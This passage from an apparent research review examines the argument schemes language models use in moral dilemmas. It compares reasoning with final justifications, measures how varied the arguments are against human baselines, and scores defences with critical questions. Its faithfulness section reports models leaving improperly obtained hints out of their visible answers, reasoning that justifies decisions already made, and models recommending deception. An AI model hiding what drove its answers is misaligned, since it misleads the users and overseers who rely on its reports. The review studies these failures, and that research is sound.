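Correcting for frequency reverses the order. Given sampling error in the retention rates, the corrected figure is between about 0.35 and 0.48 for value-based practical reasoning and between 0.43 and 0.63 for argument from consequences. These ranges overlap slightly, so argument from consequences may not be more stable. But the data give no reason to think that value-based practical reasoning is unusually stable after the correction.

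The correction makes little difference to rare schemes. Argument for an exceptional case has a retention of 60 per cent and argument from distress 53 per cent, so both probably also stay above 0.42 after correction, though each estimate rests on few pairs.

### Why consequences might gain ground

Henselmans and colleagues call the shift "rhetorical recoding". In their account, a model that presents its judgement to a reader puts the content in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short text. Consequences involve particular people and outcomes, so describing them sounds more like an argument than stating values does. They also cite the stability of value-based practical reasoning as support, but the corrected figures undermine that evidence.

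Two other findings also raise doubt. "Policy requires a report" is about as short and defensible as an argument can be, yet arguments from established rule did not become more common. The models' defences also received similar quality scores whichever scheme they used, although those scores come from later questioning and so are only indirect evidence of what is easy to defend briefly.

Length is a simpler explanation. For most of the models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. A long text has room for several goals and values, which the label "value-based practical reasoning" covers together, while a short text may have room for only one predicted consequence. Claude is a useful test case because the summary of its reasoning was only 0.6 times as long as its justification. If length explains the shift, the share of arguments from consequences should rise less for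 Claude than for the other models, or fall. The paper pools the shares across models, but someone could check this with the released data.

The difference could also come from wording. "Reporting serves patient safety, which I value" and "reporting will keep patients safe" are nearly the same argument, but a labeller might assign them different schemes. If models prefer the second wording when addressing a user, the label changes even though the argument hardly does. Researchers could test this by telling a model to rewrite its reasoning as a reply to a user while keeping every argument, and then labelling the result.

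A model has to consider both options before the verdict but only has to defend its choice afterwards, so the most prominent argument in its reasoning may favour the option it goes on to reject. Labelling each argument separately and recording which option it supports would show how much of the shift between the two texts comes from dropping arguments for the rejected option.

Whatever the cause, the shift affects the results of surveys that use only visible answers. In this study, such a survey would have counted twice as many arguments from consequences as the reasoning contained, though it would still have ranked value-based practical reasoning first by a wide margin.

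### Asking for the decision first

Samway and colleagues had models either reason before choosing whom the self-driving car should save, or choose first and then give their reasons. The consequentialist-minus-deontological score averaged 0.052 when models reasoned first and 0.230 when they chose first. These scores correspond to consequentialist shares of about 53 and 62 per cent, excluding rationales labelled "other".

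The reasons were nearly balanced when they came before the verdict and leaned towards consequences when they came after it. This description is more accurate than the abstract's claim that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, because their average of 0.052 is slightly on the consequentialist side. Only the vignettes about gender and social status had negative (deontological) averages.

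The order also affected the decisions. In vignettes with groups of different sizes, models scored 0.792 for saving the larger group when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first, so models that explained themselves afterward were often defending different choices. Oddly, models that decided first appealed to consequences more while saving fewer people. One possible reason is that a model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can cite the doctor's future contribution, which also counts as a consequentialist argument. Comparing only the vignettes on which a model made the same choice in both orders would separate the effect on the argument from the effect on the verdict.

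The prompts also differed in a section heading. Models kept writing the section headed "Scratchpad" first even when the instructions put it second, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the decide-first version. The new heading could have changed the style of the explanations. The human check of the judge model also covered only answers in which the reasoning came first, so the judge's accuracy on explanations written after the verdict is unknown.

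In the decide-first version of MoralLens, ordinary models wrote nothing before the verdict, so this experiment is not a replication of the one by Henselmans and colleagues, whose models reasoned before writing a justification. Text written before a verdict is also not always less consequentialist. In five of six comparisons, the deliberation of a reasoning model scored as more consequentialist than the step-by-step reasoning of a similar ordinary model.

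Other experiments confirm that order affects verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four older models assign blame in personal conflicts from an online forum. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, while repeating the original prompt changed 8.3 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller than this gap, because the 22.8 per cent figure comes from a sample that overrepresents the kinds of verdict that change most easily.

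Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 scenarios with thinking mode on and off. Each model also named the ethical framework behind its answer, choosing from six options. Depending on the model, thinking changed the verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios and the named framework in 9 to 19 per cent.

However, the framework also varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when Madur repeated a question three times with the same settings. Comparing the majority answers removes only some of this variation. A study of argument schemes would likewise need to measure how often two justifications of the same verdict get different schemes. If they often do, a difference between one justification and the reasoning is weak evidence of a systematic difference.

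### Encrypted and summarised reasoning

GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted, so people outside OpenAI can classify its justifications but can't check whether the same arguments appeared in its reasoning. This is a serious gap because they couldn't tell if the model used one scheme of argument in its reasoning and a different one in its justifications.

When a model supplies only a summary of its reasoning, readers can compare the justification with that summary but not with the reasoning itself. If the two have different schemes, the difference may come from the model or the summariser, and the summariser may also have produced a match by removing a difference. Gemini had the highest agreement in the study and Claude nearly the lowest, though both supplied only summaries, so summarising has no obvious consistent effect on agreement.

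Summaries can also contain very little argument. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades moral reasoning against criteria written by people, reproduces a reasoning trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the trace is a series of notes, each under a heading, about mapping the impact of each action, consolidating thoughts and outlining a response. A labeller can tell from these notes that the model considered consequences, but they contain few premises from which to reconstruct an argument.

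Four of the models that Henselmans and colleagues tested (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) exposed their reasoning without encryption or a provider's summary. Their agreement rates, all between 77 and 79 per cent, are the study's best figures for comparing reasoning with justification, though they still depend on a single labeller.

### Whether reasoning shows what drove the answer

Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the factors that drove the answer. They commonly test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and, when the model follows the hint, checking whether its reasoning mentions it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it only 25 to 39 per cent of the time.

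*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) applied this test separately to the reasoning and the visible answer. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions and followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Answers left out some kinds of hint more often than others. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. When it was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer, it appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7 per cent of cases. If moral justifications work similarly, appeals to experts should carry over from the reasoning to the visible answer more often than considerations that would look bad there.

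However, these questions were factual, and Young detected hints by searching for keywords such as "expert" and "source". A reasoning text of several thousand words is more likely than a short answer to contain such a word by chance, so the 55.4 per cent figure may be too high. But a keyword search also misses paraphrases in both texts.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would use a software tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. If models settle moral verdicts this early, the reasoning they write before stating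 a verdict is also a kind of justification.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. In its main experiment, a probe predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but with an accuracy of 0.857 one token before. This is less of a problem for Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probe predicted decisions before the reasoning began and who also changed those decisions by intervening. But the decisions were about using tools, and the findings may not apply to a dilemma about a nurse.

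Written reasoning also appears to affect models' moral choices. In 30 cases, *MoReBench* replaced the reasoning of three models with text written by a human expert. The models changed their choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time when the expert argued for the action they had rejected, compared with 1 to 10 per cent when the expert argued for their original choice.

*MoReBench* concludes that the reasoning is probably faithful. The experiment shows that models act on the reasoning in their context, but not that their own reasoning is complete or that they wrote it before leaning towards a verdict. A persuasive essay for the other side could overturn a verdict whether the model reached it before or after writing its reasoning.

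*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that a model's moral reasoning can leave out much of what leads to its verdict. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise they would lose by crediting a teammate. They removed the decision from Gemma 27B's reasoning and had another model predict it from the remaining text, which averaged nearly 1,000 words. The second model predicted correctly for about 97 per cent of the texts that led to an honest recommendation and 53 per cent of those that led to a deceptive one.

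The reasoning predicts the verdict better than chance, although Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance. The predictor predicted deception in 53 per cent of the deceptive cases but only about 3 per cent of the honest ones, and random guessing would give equal rates. Still, it predicted honesty for nearly half of the texts that ended in deception. Many of these texts read like balanced surveys of both options, so a scheme label would do little to explain why the model chose to deceive.

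Faithfulness may depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may need written steps for a hard calculation, but it can reach a verdict on the nurse without them, so its reasoning about moral dilemmas is probably less likely to be faithful.

Researchers can test whether an argument matters by deleting it. They could take reasoning texts in which an open-weight model cites hospital policy, delete that argument just before the model gives its verdict, and let the model finish. As a control, they would delete a passage of the same length that contains no argument. If deleting the policy argument changes the verdict more often than deleting the control passage, the written argument contributed to the verdict. The policy would still be in the prompt, so finding no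 difference wouldn't show that the model ignored it. Comparing the sampling plan's versions with and without the policy sentence would test that better.

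## Measuring how narrow the range of arguments is

In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, value-based practical reasoning made up about 72 per cent of the schemes in the models' reasoning. It is hard to judge how narrow that is without knowing how people argue about the same questions. A scheme count also doesn't measure how varied the content of the arguments is.

### Five measures

Suppose a model uses one scheme for 72 per cent of its arguments, another for 8 per cent, and five more for 4 per cent each. The first two shares match those Henselmans and colleagues found in the reasoning texts, and the other five are made up to bring the total to 100 per cent.

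The **largest share**, the percentage of arguments that use the model's most common scheme, is 72 per cent. This measure is easy to understand, but it would be the same whether the model used one other scheme or twenty.

**Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the next argument's scheme is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of scheme i. Entropy is zero when a model uses a single scheme and highest when it uses every scheme equally. The example gives 1.56 bits. Researchers often divide by the highest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1, but that score depends on how many schemes are on the list. The same example scores 0.56 on a list of seven schemes and 0.42 on a list of thirteen.

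**Effective number of schemes.** This is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.72² + 0.08² + 5 × 0.04²) = 1 / 0.533 ≈ 1.9

The effective number of schemes is 1.9, so the model's arguments are as concentrated as if it used 1.9 schemes equally often. The sum of the squared shares, 0.533, is the chance that two arguments picked at random have the same scheme. The effective number is easier to picture than entropy, but rare schemes barely affect it. It stays between 1.85 and 1.91 however the last 20 per cent of arguments is divided, provided no other scheme exceeds 8 per cent.

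**Distance from a human distribution.** The measures above ignore which schemes a model uses. A model that argued from established rule 72 per cent of the time, and used value-based practical reasoning for only 4 per cent, would also have an effective number of 1.9. A simple distance between two sets of shares, p and q, is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It gives the proportion of arguments that would need a different label for the two sets to match, which is 0.68 for those two models. If q comes from people, the result depends on which people. A small distance also doesn't mean that the model argues well, because a model could match the human shares exactly and still apply every principle badly. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning, separates whether a model reflects people's values from whether it applies moral principles correctly.

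The **rate of unique arguments** is the share of arguments that nobody else in the group makes. It measures content, and it depends on how similar two arguments must be to count as the same.

Small samples make any group look narrower than it is. If the true effective number is 6, ten arguments will typically give about 4. Replacing the sum of squared shares with Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where nᵢ is the count for each scheme and n is the total, removes most of this bias. Labelling errors usually make a group look wider than it is. If a model always used the same scheme, and a labeller got it right 80 per cent of the time and spread its mistakes over twelve others, the model's effective number would appear to be about 1.6 rather than 1.

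### Human shares from *EthiX*

The 686 arguments in *EthiX* are the obvious source for how often people use each type of argument. Arguments from consequences, positive and negative combined, make up 25 per cent of them, examples and values 17 per cent each, cause to effect 13, expert opinion 12, alternatives 8 and analogy 7.

| Measure | Invented model | *EthiX*, seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 72% | 25% |
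| Entropy | 1.56 bits | 2.69 bits |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 6.0 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that people use three times as many schemes as models do.

The lists of categories differ. Without the merger, the effective number for *EthiX* is 7.4, so merging one pair of categories changes it by more than a fifth. If *EthiX* had a category for value-based practical reasoning, and labellers had used it for every argument from values or consequences, the human figure would fall to 3.9.

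The units of text being labelled also differ. Henselmans and colleagues gave one label to each whole answer, while the typical text in *EthiX* is a single claim of about 20 words. The sample paragraph about the nurse counts as one case of value-based practical reasoning when labelled as a whole, but has an effective number of 4 when labelled claim by claim.

*EthiX* also leaves out the rare schemes that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found, so the full set of human arguments was more varied than the published one. But the published set contains less repetition than independent answers would, because Kialo users can see what others have written and the annotator screened some replies for originality. The models answered each dilemma without seeing any other answer. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

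### Variety of scheme and variety of content

Five answers about the nurse could all be arguments from consequences, each based on a different prediction: the next patient will be hurt, the colleague will grow careless, the hospital will be sued, the ward will lose its patients' trust, or the nurse will be disciplined for keeping quiet. The effective number of schemes would be 1, even though no two answers make the same point.

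Several schemes can also support the same claim. A study therefore has to classify both schemes and content to show whether models keep using the same kinds of inference and whether they keep making the same points.

### Content in public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of content. It draws on 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series "Room for Debate", in which invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) answered the same questions, producing 23,381 essays.

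Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Pairs labelled equivalent or strongly overlapping counted as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and the model's judgements of which pairs matched agreed with each researcher's 93 per cent of the time.

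An argument is unique if it matches no other in its group. But an argument is more likely to find a match in a large group than in a small one, so Kim and colleagues calculated the rate for samples of equal size:

U = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of matches argument i has, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

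Suppose nine people each give their main reason for reporting the error. Two give the same reason and the other seven all differ. A sample of five that includes one of the two matching arguments also includes four of the other eight arguments. The chance that its match is not among those four is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. The unique rate is therefore (7 × 1 + 2 × ½) / 9, or 89 per cent. Counting only the seven unmatched arguments would give 78 per cent.

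In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent. Memorisation of the debates doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it remained in the six most recent forums (84.0 against 35.6 per cent), most of which appeared after at least one model's training data ended.

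One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument, while others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences and the futility of rigid control in suburban life.

Two features of the design probably widen the gap. First, Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each model but reduced them to one representative main argument before comparing the models. This removes each model's less typical arguments but keeps the unusual human ones. The 3.4 per cent therefore shows how far the typical answers of different models coincide, not how often one model repeats itself. Comparing a random essay from each model would be fairer, and the existing essays are enough to do this. Second, the human writers were invited,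 and an editor has little reason to invite two people who will make the same point.

#### Supporting arguments

Essays that defend the same main argument can support it in different ways. In 16 debates where enough people and all five models shared a main argument, 41.0 per cent of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. When only equivalent arguments count as matches, the figures rise to 94.9 and 60.6 per cent, so the models were often making closely related points instead of identical ones.

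People's supporting arguments tended to be more specific than models'. One person, for example, cited the flood protection that was missing when Hurricane Sandy struck. Models more often cited unnamed research or described a general principle. General claims overlap more easily than specific ones, which may explain part of the difference in unique rates.

Models also reused supporting arguments across opposite sides of a debate about twice as often as people did (12.7 per cent compared with 6.5 per cent, in 26 debates). Their essays followed a more regular plan. After a supporting paragraph, models went straight to a proposal 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent for people.

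#### What asking for variety recovered

Kim and colleagues also told each model to write several essays in one response and to vary the claims, support and structure as widely as possible. The unique rate within each model's set was 45 per cent for GPT, 53 for Minimax, 58 for Claude, 63 for DeepSeek and 82 for Gemini. The comparable human rate, using every writer in each debate, was 62 per cent. So some models can produce arguments as varied as people's when asked to.

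They were not always the same arguments that people made, however.

| Human main arguments in the *New York Times* debates | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| By a single model | 50–55% |
| By at least one of the five models | 73.9% |
| By at least one, if several people made the argument | 98.1% |
| By at least one, if only one person made it | 67.8% |

A model asked for variety can recover half of the human arguments, which may be about as many as another handful of people would. If 65 per cent of human arguments have no match among up to four other writers, a second panel of about five similar writers would match only around 40 per cent. That estimate is rough, and independent writers might overlap more than a panel chosen by an editor.

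Asking for variety helped less with supporting arguments, where the share that were unique rose from 9.1 to 22.9 per cent. Giving a model a particular writer's main argument, background and tone also helped only a little. When the same model wrote for different writers who shared a main argument, 18.4 per cent of its supporting arguments were unique.

### Values and themes in everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models more closely, using the same dilemmas and the same labelling method for both. The dilemmas are 1,618 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. People had written 51,776 judgements of these conflicts, each with a reason, and the researchers collected a matching number from models. A language-model classifier extracted the values in each reason, and the researchers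 grouped these values into 60 types.

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' value mentions and 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. These shares imply that the effective number of values is about 10 for models and at least 37 for people.

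The gap is much smaller within a single dilemma, where the average entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the scale is based on all 60 values, these averages are equivalent to about ten equally common values for people and seven for models. People therefore seem to change the values they invoke from one dilemma to the next more than models do. Some of this difference could come from sampling, because about 32 comments on a dilemma may not include every value people would bring to it.

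The classifier may also have exaggerated the range of people's arguments. Forum comments are often short or sarcastic, and errors in classifying them would scatter the labels over many values. But such errors alone don't obviously explain why the difference between people and models was largest in the dilemmas that divided people most.

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used broader categories. Seven models judged 10,826 posts from the same forum and explained each verdict in a paragraph. Six classifiers, trained on more than 300,000 labelled posts, tagged the explanations for fairness and proportionality, feelings, harm and offence, honesty, relational obligation, and social norms. An explanation could have several tags.

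The models differed in which themes they invoked, with some more sensitive to fairness and others to harm. They also often disagreed about the verdict. In one post, a woman with social anxiety asks a sibling to buy her emergency contraception, and the sibling tells her to get it herself. The seven models gave four verdicts, ranging from blaming nobody to blaming both siblings.

This looks like the opposite of the convergence that Kim and colleagues found. The different tasks could explain it, since assigning blame leaves less room for compromise than writing an essay does. The models' age could also explain it, because the seven models include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer models may have become more alike. Running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 on the same posts would help separate these explanations. The theme tags also need checking, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen inspected only about 100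 predictions, and the classifiers learned from posts describing dilemmas, not from explanations of verdicts. If an explanation restates a post about a lie, the classifiers may tag it for honesty even if its argument doesn't appeal to honesty.

### Argument types in essays written with a model

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at argument types more directly. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of the essay. GPT-4o then labelled the types of argument in each essay.

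The essays of heavy users contained more appeals to expert opinion (p < 0.01) and statistics (p < 0.0001) than those written without a model, and fewer to personal experience. Pronouns were also about 50 per cent less common in the heavy users' essays, which supports the finding on personal experience. These essays were 69 per cent more likely to be neutral on the question.

The comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because people chose how much to use the model. Those who had the model do the writing may have had less to say about their own lives. A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. Three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, while the students' own revisions typically changed any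 part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

The mix of arguments can change without becoming narrower. If people rarely cite experts or statistics, adding them could raise the effective number of argument types in an essay. The evidence of narrowing comes from a separate comparison of the essays' overall meaning, in which the heavy users' essays clustered tightly and those written without a model were widely spread.

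### When a narrow range is a fault

The models may have used value-based practical reasoning so often only because the dilemmas were alike. There is also nothing wrong with repeating a good argument. If hospital policy clearly requires the nurse to report the error, five models that all cite the policy are more helpful than four that cite it and one that cites an expert who doesn't exist. Some arguments are unique because nobody else thought they were worth making. Kim and colleagues point out that they measured diversity, not quality.

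A model also has good reason to avoid some types of argument. It has never worked on a hospital ward, for example, so an appeal to its own experience there would be false. But a nurse who asks a model to improve a statement to the hospital does have that experience, and the statement would be weaker if the model removed references to it.

A narrow range of arguments is more worrying when a model keeps using the same ones after the facts change. Arguments of the same type can also fail together. For example, five defences that all assume a hospital acts on its reports give little more support than one, because evidence that it doesn't would defeat them all.

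A person who always argues from consequences influences a few friends, while a popular model may give the same argument to millions. Even if each answer is reasonable, the public could be left with fewer arguments to consider. Automatic evaluators' preference for common arguments could reinforce this narrowing. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns against pushing models towards a single answer where legitimate values compete, since this may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture. The warning applies best to questions that divide informed people, because a wider range of arguments for the wrong side of a question with a clear answer would be no improvement.

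Not every kind of uniformity matters equally. The high-stage explanations in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, for example, can still rest on different principles.

### A matched comparison of people and models

To find out whether models use a narrower range of arguments than people, researchers need to give both the same dilemmas and instructions. One workable design uses 60 dilemmas and 200 people, each of whom answers 12, which gives 40 human answers per dilemma. Each model answers every dilemma 40 times in separate conversations. Half of the dilemmas should have two versions that differ by one relevant fact, such as whether a policy exists, and each person should see only one version.

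When each person answers 12 dilemmas, researchers can compare a model with an individual as well as with a crowd. A crowd usually looks more varied than any of its members. If half the people always argue from rules and the other half always argue from consequences, the crowd has an effective number of 2, but each person has an effective number of 1. To compare a model with one person, researchers can sample one model answer for each of that person's 12 dilemmas.

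Several other differences need controlling:

- **Length and explicitness.** Both groups should have the same word limit. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, broke down 3,175 arguments into premises, including unstated ones. Model-written arguments had about 2.7 premises per 100 words, and *New York Times* debate essays about 2.0. A labeller could therefore find more arguments in a model's answer simply because it is denser.
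- **Help from AI.** About half of the people whom Abdulhai and colleagues allowed to use a model relied on it heavily. The human answers must come from people writing without one.
- **Verdicts.** Researchers should also compare only those answers that reach the same verdict.
- **Labels.** The same labellers should split both sets of answers into arguments, without knowing who wrote them. Converting each argument to plain premises and a conclusion first would hide much of the style. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) pairs each premise in a debate with the claim it supports, then scores the pair on ten values at once, which avoids forcing a choice when an argument appeals to several.

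If answers to the same dilemma have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,400 human answers carry as much information as about 190 independent ones. The standard error for a scheme with a 50 per cent share would be just under 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as that between 72 and 50 per cent.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model and the crowd concentrate on the same schemes | The dilemmas call for those schemes |
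| The model is narrower than the crowd but similar to an individual | It argues like one person, which matters mainly because it answers so many |
| The model is narrower than most individuals, and a new fact changes its arguments less than theirs | It has a fixed habit |
| The schemes are equally varied but the model's unique rate is lower | It makes the same points in different forms |

A cheaper pilot could use *EthiX*. Researchers would give a model its 22 debate questions and ask for single claims of about 20 words, as many per debate as the dataset contains. They would show the model the claims already made, as Kialo does for its users, then label the new claims with the same key and keep the same eight schemes. If the same people also relabelled a sample of the original claims, researchers could see how much of any remaining gap comes from the labellers.

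## Testing the arguments with critical questions

A model that argues the same way every time may still have a good argument. Researchers can check by asking it the scheme's critical questions and judging its answers. Each scheme has its own questions, so the model has to defend the argument it chose, whatever verdict it reached.

### Seventeen questions for one defence

Suppose a model gives this defence:

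> The nurse should report the error. The hospital will then know what happened and can prevent the next one, and patients' safety matters most.

This is value-based practical reasoning, in which reporting serves the goal of preventing the next error and the value of patient safety.

Walton's simpler schemes for practical reasoning have four critical questions. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, expanded these to sixteen, partly because "goal" can mean several things. In their example, someone in Liverpool takes a train to London to say goodbye to a friend leaving for Australia. If the aim is to be in London, the traveller could drive there instead. If the aim is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow. If what matters is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

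*Value-based Argumentation* lists the sixteen questions and a seventeenth that Atkinson and Bench-Capon added later. The right-hand column has versions adapted to the nurse.

| General question | For the nurse |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Did the colleague really give the wrong dose? |
| Would the action have the stated result? | Would a report tell the hospital what happened? |
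| Would that result achieve the goal? | Would the hospital use it to prevent the next error? |
| Does the goal promote the value? | Would preventing such errors make patients safer? |
| Is there another way to get the same result? | Could someone else tell the hospital? |
| Is there another way to reach the goal? | Could the ward prevent a repeat without a report? |
| Is there another way to promote the value? | Could the nurse protect patients better by doing something else? |
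| Does a side effect harm the same value? | Would fear of reports make staff hide their errors? |
| Does a side effect harm another value? | Would reporting betray the colleague's trust? |
| Does the action promote another value? | Would reporting also be more honest? |
| Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | Would it prevent the nurse from supporting the colleague in private? |
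| Are the circumstances possible? | Could a wrong dose leave the patient unharmed? |
| Is the action possible? | Can the nurse file a report before the shift ends? |
| Is the result possible? | Can a hospital learn the cause of an error from a report? |
| Can anyone achieve the goal? | Are errors like this preventable? |
| Is the value legitimate? | Is patient safety worth promoting? |
| Could other people's actions change the result? | Could whoever receives the report ignore it? |

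Some of these questions matter little here because nobody doubts that patient safety is worth promoting. The question about honesty challenges the stated motive but not the verdict. Researchers should avoid adding facts when they rephrase the questions. For example, "Would the strict new manager fire the colleague?" would introduce a manager who isn't in the dilemma, and the model could then argue about that manager.

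### Questions that facts can't settle

Whether the hospital acts on reports is a question of fact. Whether patient safety matters more than loyalty to a colleague is not, and reasonable people may rank the two differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent this by linking each argument to a value and describing an audience by how it ranks the values. An attack on an argument succeeds only if the audience doesn't prefer the value behind the argument under attack:

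a defeats b for an audience if a attacks b and the audience does not rank val(b) above val(a)

Here val(a) is the value that argument a promotes. Suppose an argument for reporting the error promotes safety, and an argument for staying silent promotes loyalty. The two arguments attack each other, and an audience accepts the one whose value it ranks higher.

Suppose we learn that the hospital throws reports away unread. Factual arguments promote the value "truth", which every audience must rank first so that nobody can reject a fact by preferring another value. For every audience, therefore, the argument from safety fails and the argument for silence stands, at least until somebody offers another reason to report, such as honesty.

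A model can give a good answer about loyalty without persuading everyone, as long as it explains which value it puts first and why. A judge who marks the answer down for its ranking of values is grading the model's conclusion rather than its argument.

### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

Henselmans and colleagues judged answers by three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier:

- **Acceptability.** It is reasonable to believe the premises.
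- **Relevance.** The premises bear on the conclusion.
- **Good grounds, or sufficiency.** Together, the premises give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

Allen (2013, *Informal Logic*) quotes Govier's fuller definition, under which a premise is acceptable if the person addressed could reasonably accept it. On a rival view, premises must be true. Acceptability is easier to apply to a short dilemma, because a judge can reasonably accept that hospitals usually act on reports even without knowing whether the hospital in the dilemma does.

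The criteria are not independent. An answer that fails on relevance also fails on sufficiency, because irrelevant premises can't give enough support. But an answer can be acceptable and relevant and still fail on sufficiency.

Here are strong and weak answers to three of the nurse's questions.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Weak answer fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the hospital prevent the next error? | It can't fix a cause it doesn't know about. A report may not lead to a fix, but silence makes one much less likely. | It might, perhaps, depending on the hospital. | Sufficiency |
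| Could the ward prevent a repeat without a report? | A quiet word would warn today's staff, but it wouldn't change labels or procedures. | Honest nurses report their errors. | Relevance and sufficiency |
| Would reporting betray the colleague's trust? | Yes, and it could lead to discipline. But the report can say that nobody was hurt, and the next patient may be less lucky. | No, hospitals never punish honest mistakes. | Acceptability |

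The last strong answer includes a drawback of the verdict and a reason the verdict still holds. The weak answer beside it is false, but would otherwise be a good reply.

Henselmans and colleagues' scale is equivalent to giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. On that scale, the strong answers average 1. The weak answers average 5/9, or 0.56, although each fails at least one criterion. A poor defence can therefore average above 0.5.

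### How nine models did

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scheme for each text and rephrased the scheme's critical questions, and the model under test then answered them. Claude and GPT-5.4 each scored the answers one by one, then scored the defence as a whole on the same three criteria. Both judges scored the same 3,389 defences, which gave 6,778 overall assessments. The number of ratings implies about six questions per defence, far fewer than the seventeen above.

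A defence failed if any single answer, or the defence as a whole, got the lowest mark on any criterion. This happened in 18.2 per cent of defences.

| Model | Failed | Average score | Sufficiency of the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
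| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The last column covers only defences of the justification, because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted.

Nearly all the failures were about sufficiency. Arguments almost never failed on relevance (under 0.5 per cent for every model) and rarely failed on acceptability. Claude's defence as a whole was insufficient 51.1 per cent of the time, while Llama more often gave individual answers with too little support (46.9 per cent).

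Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models are comfortably capable of defending their reasoning, since every average is well above 0.5. But near-perfect relevance scores raise those averages. Most models scored close to 0.5 on the sufficiency of the whole defence, so a typical defence only partly dealt with the questions.

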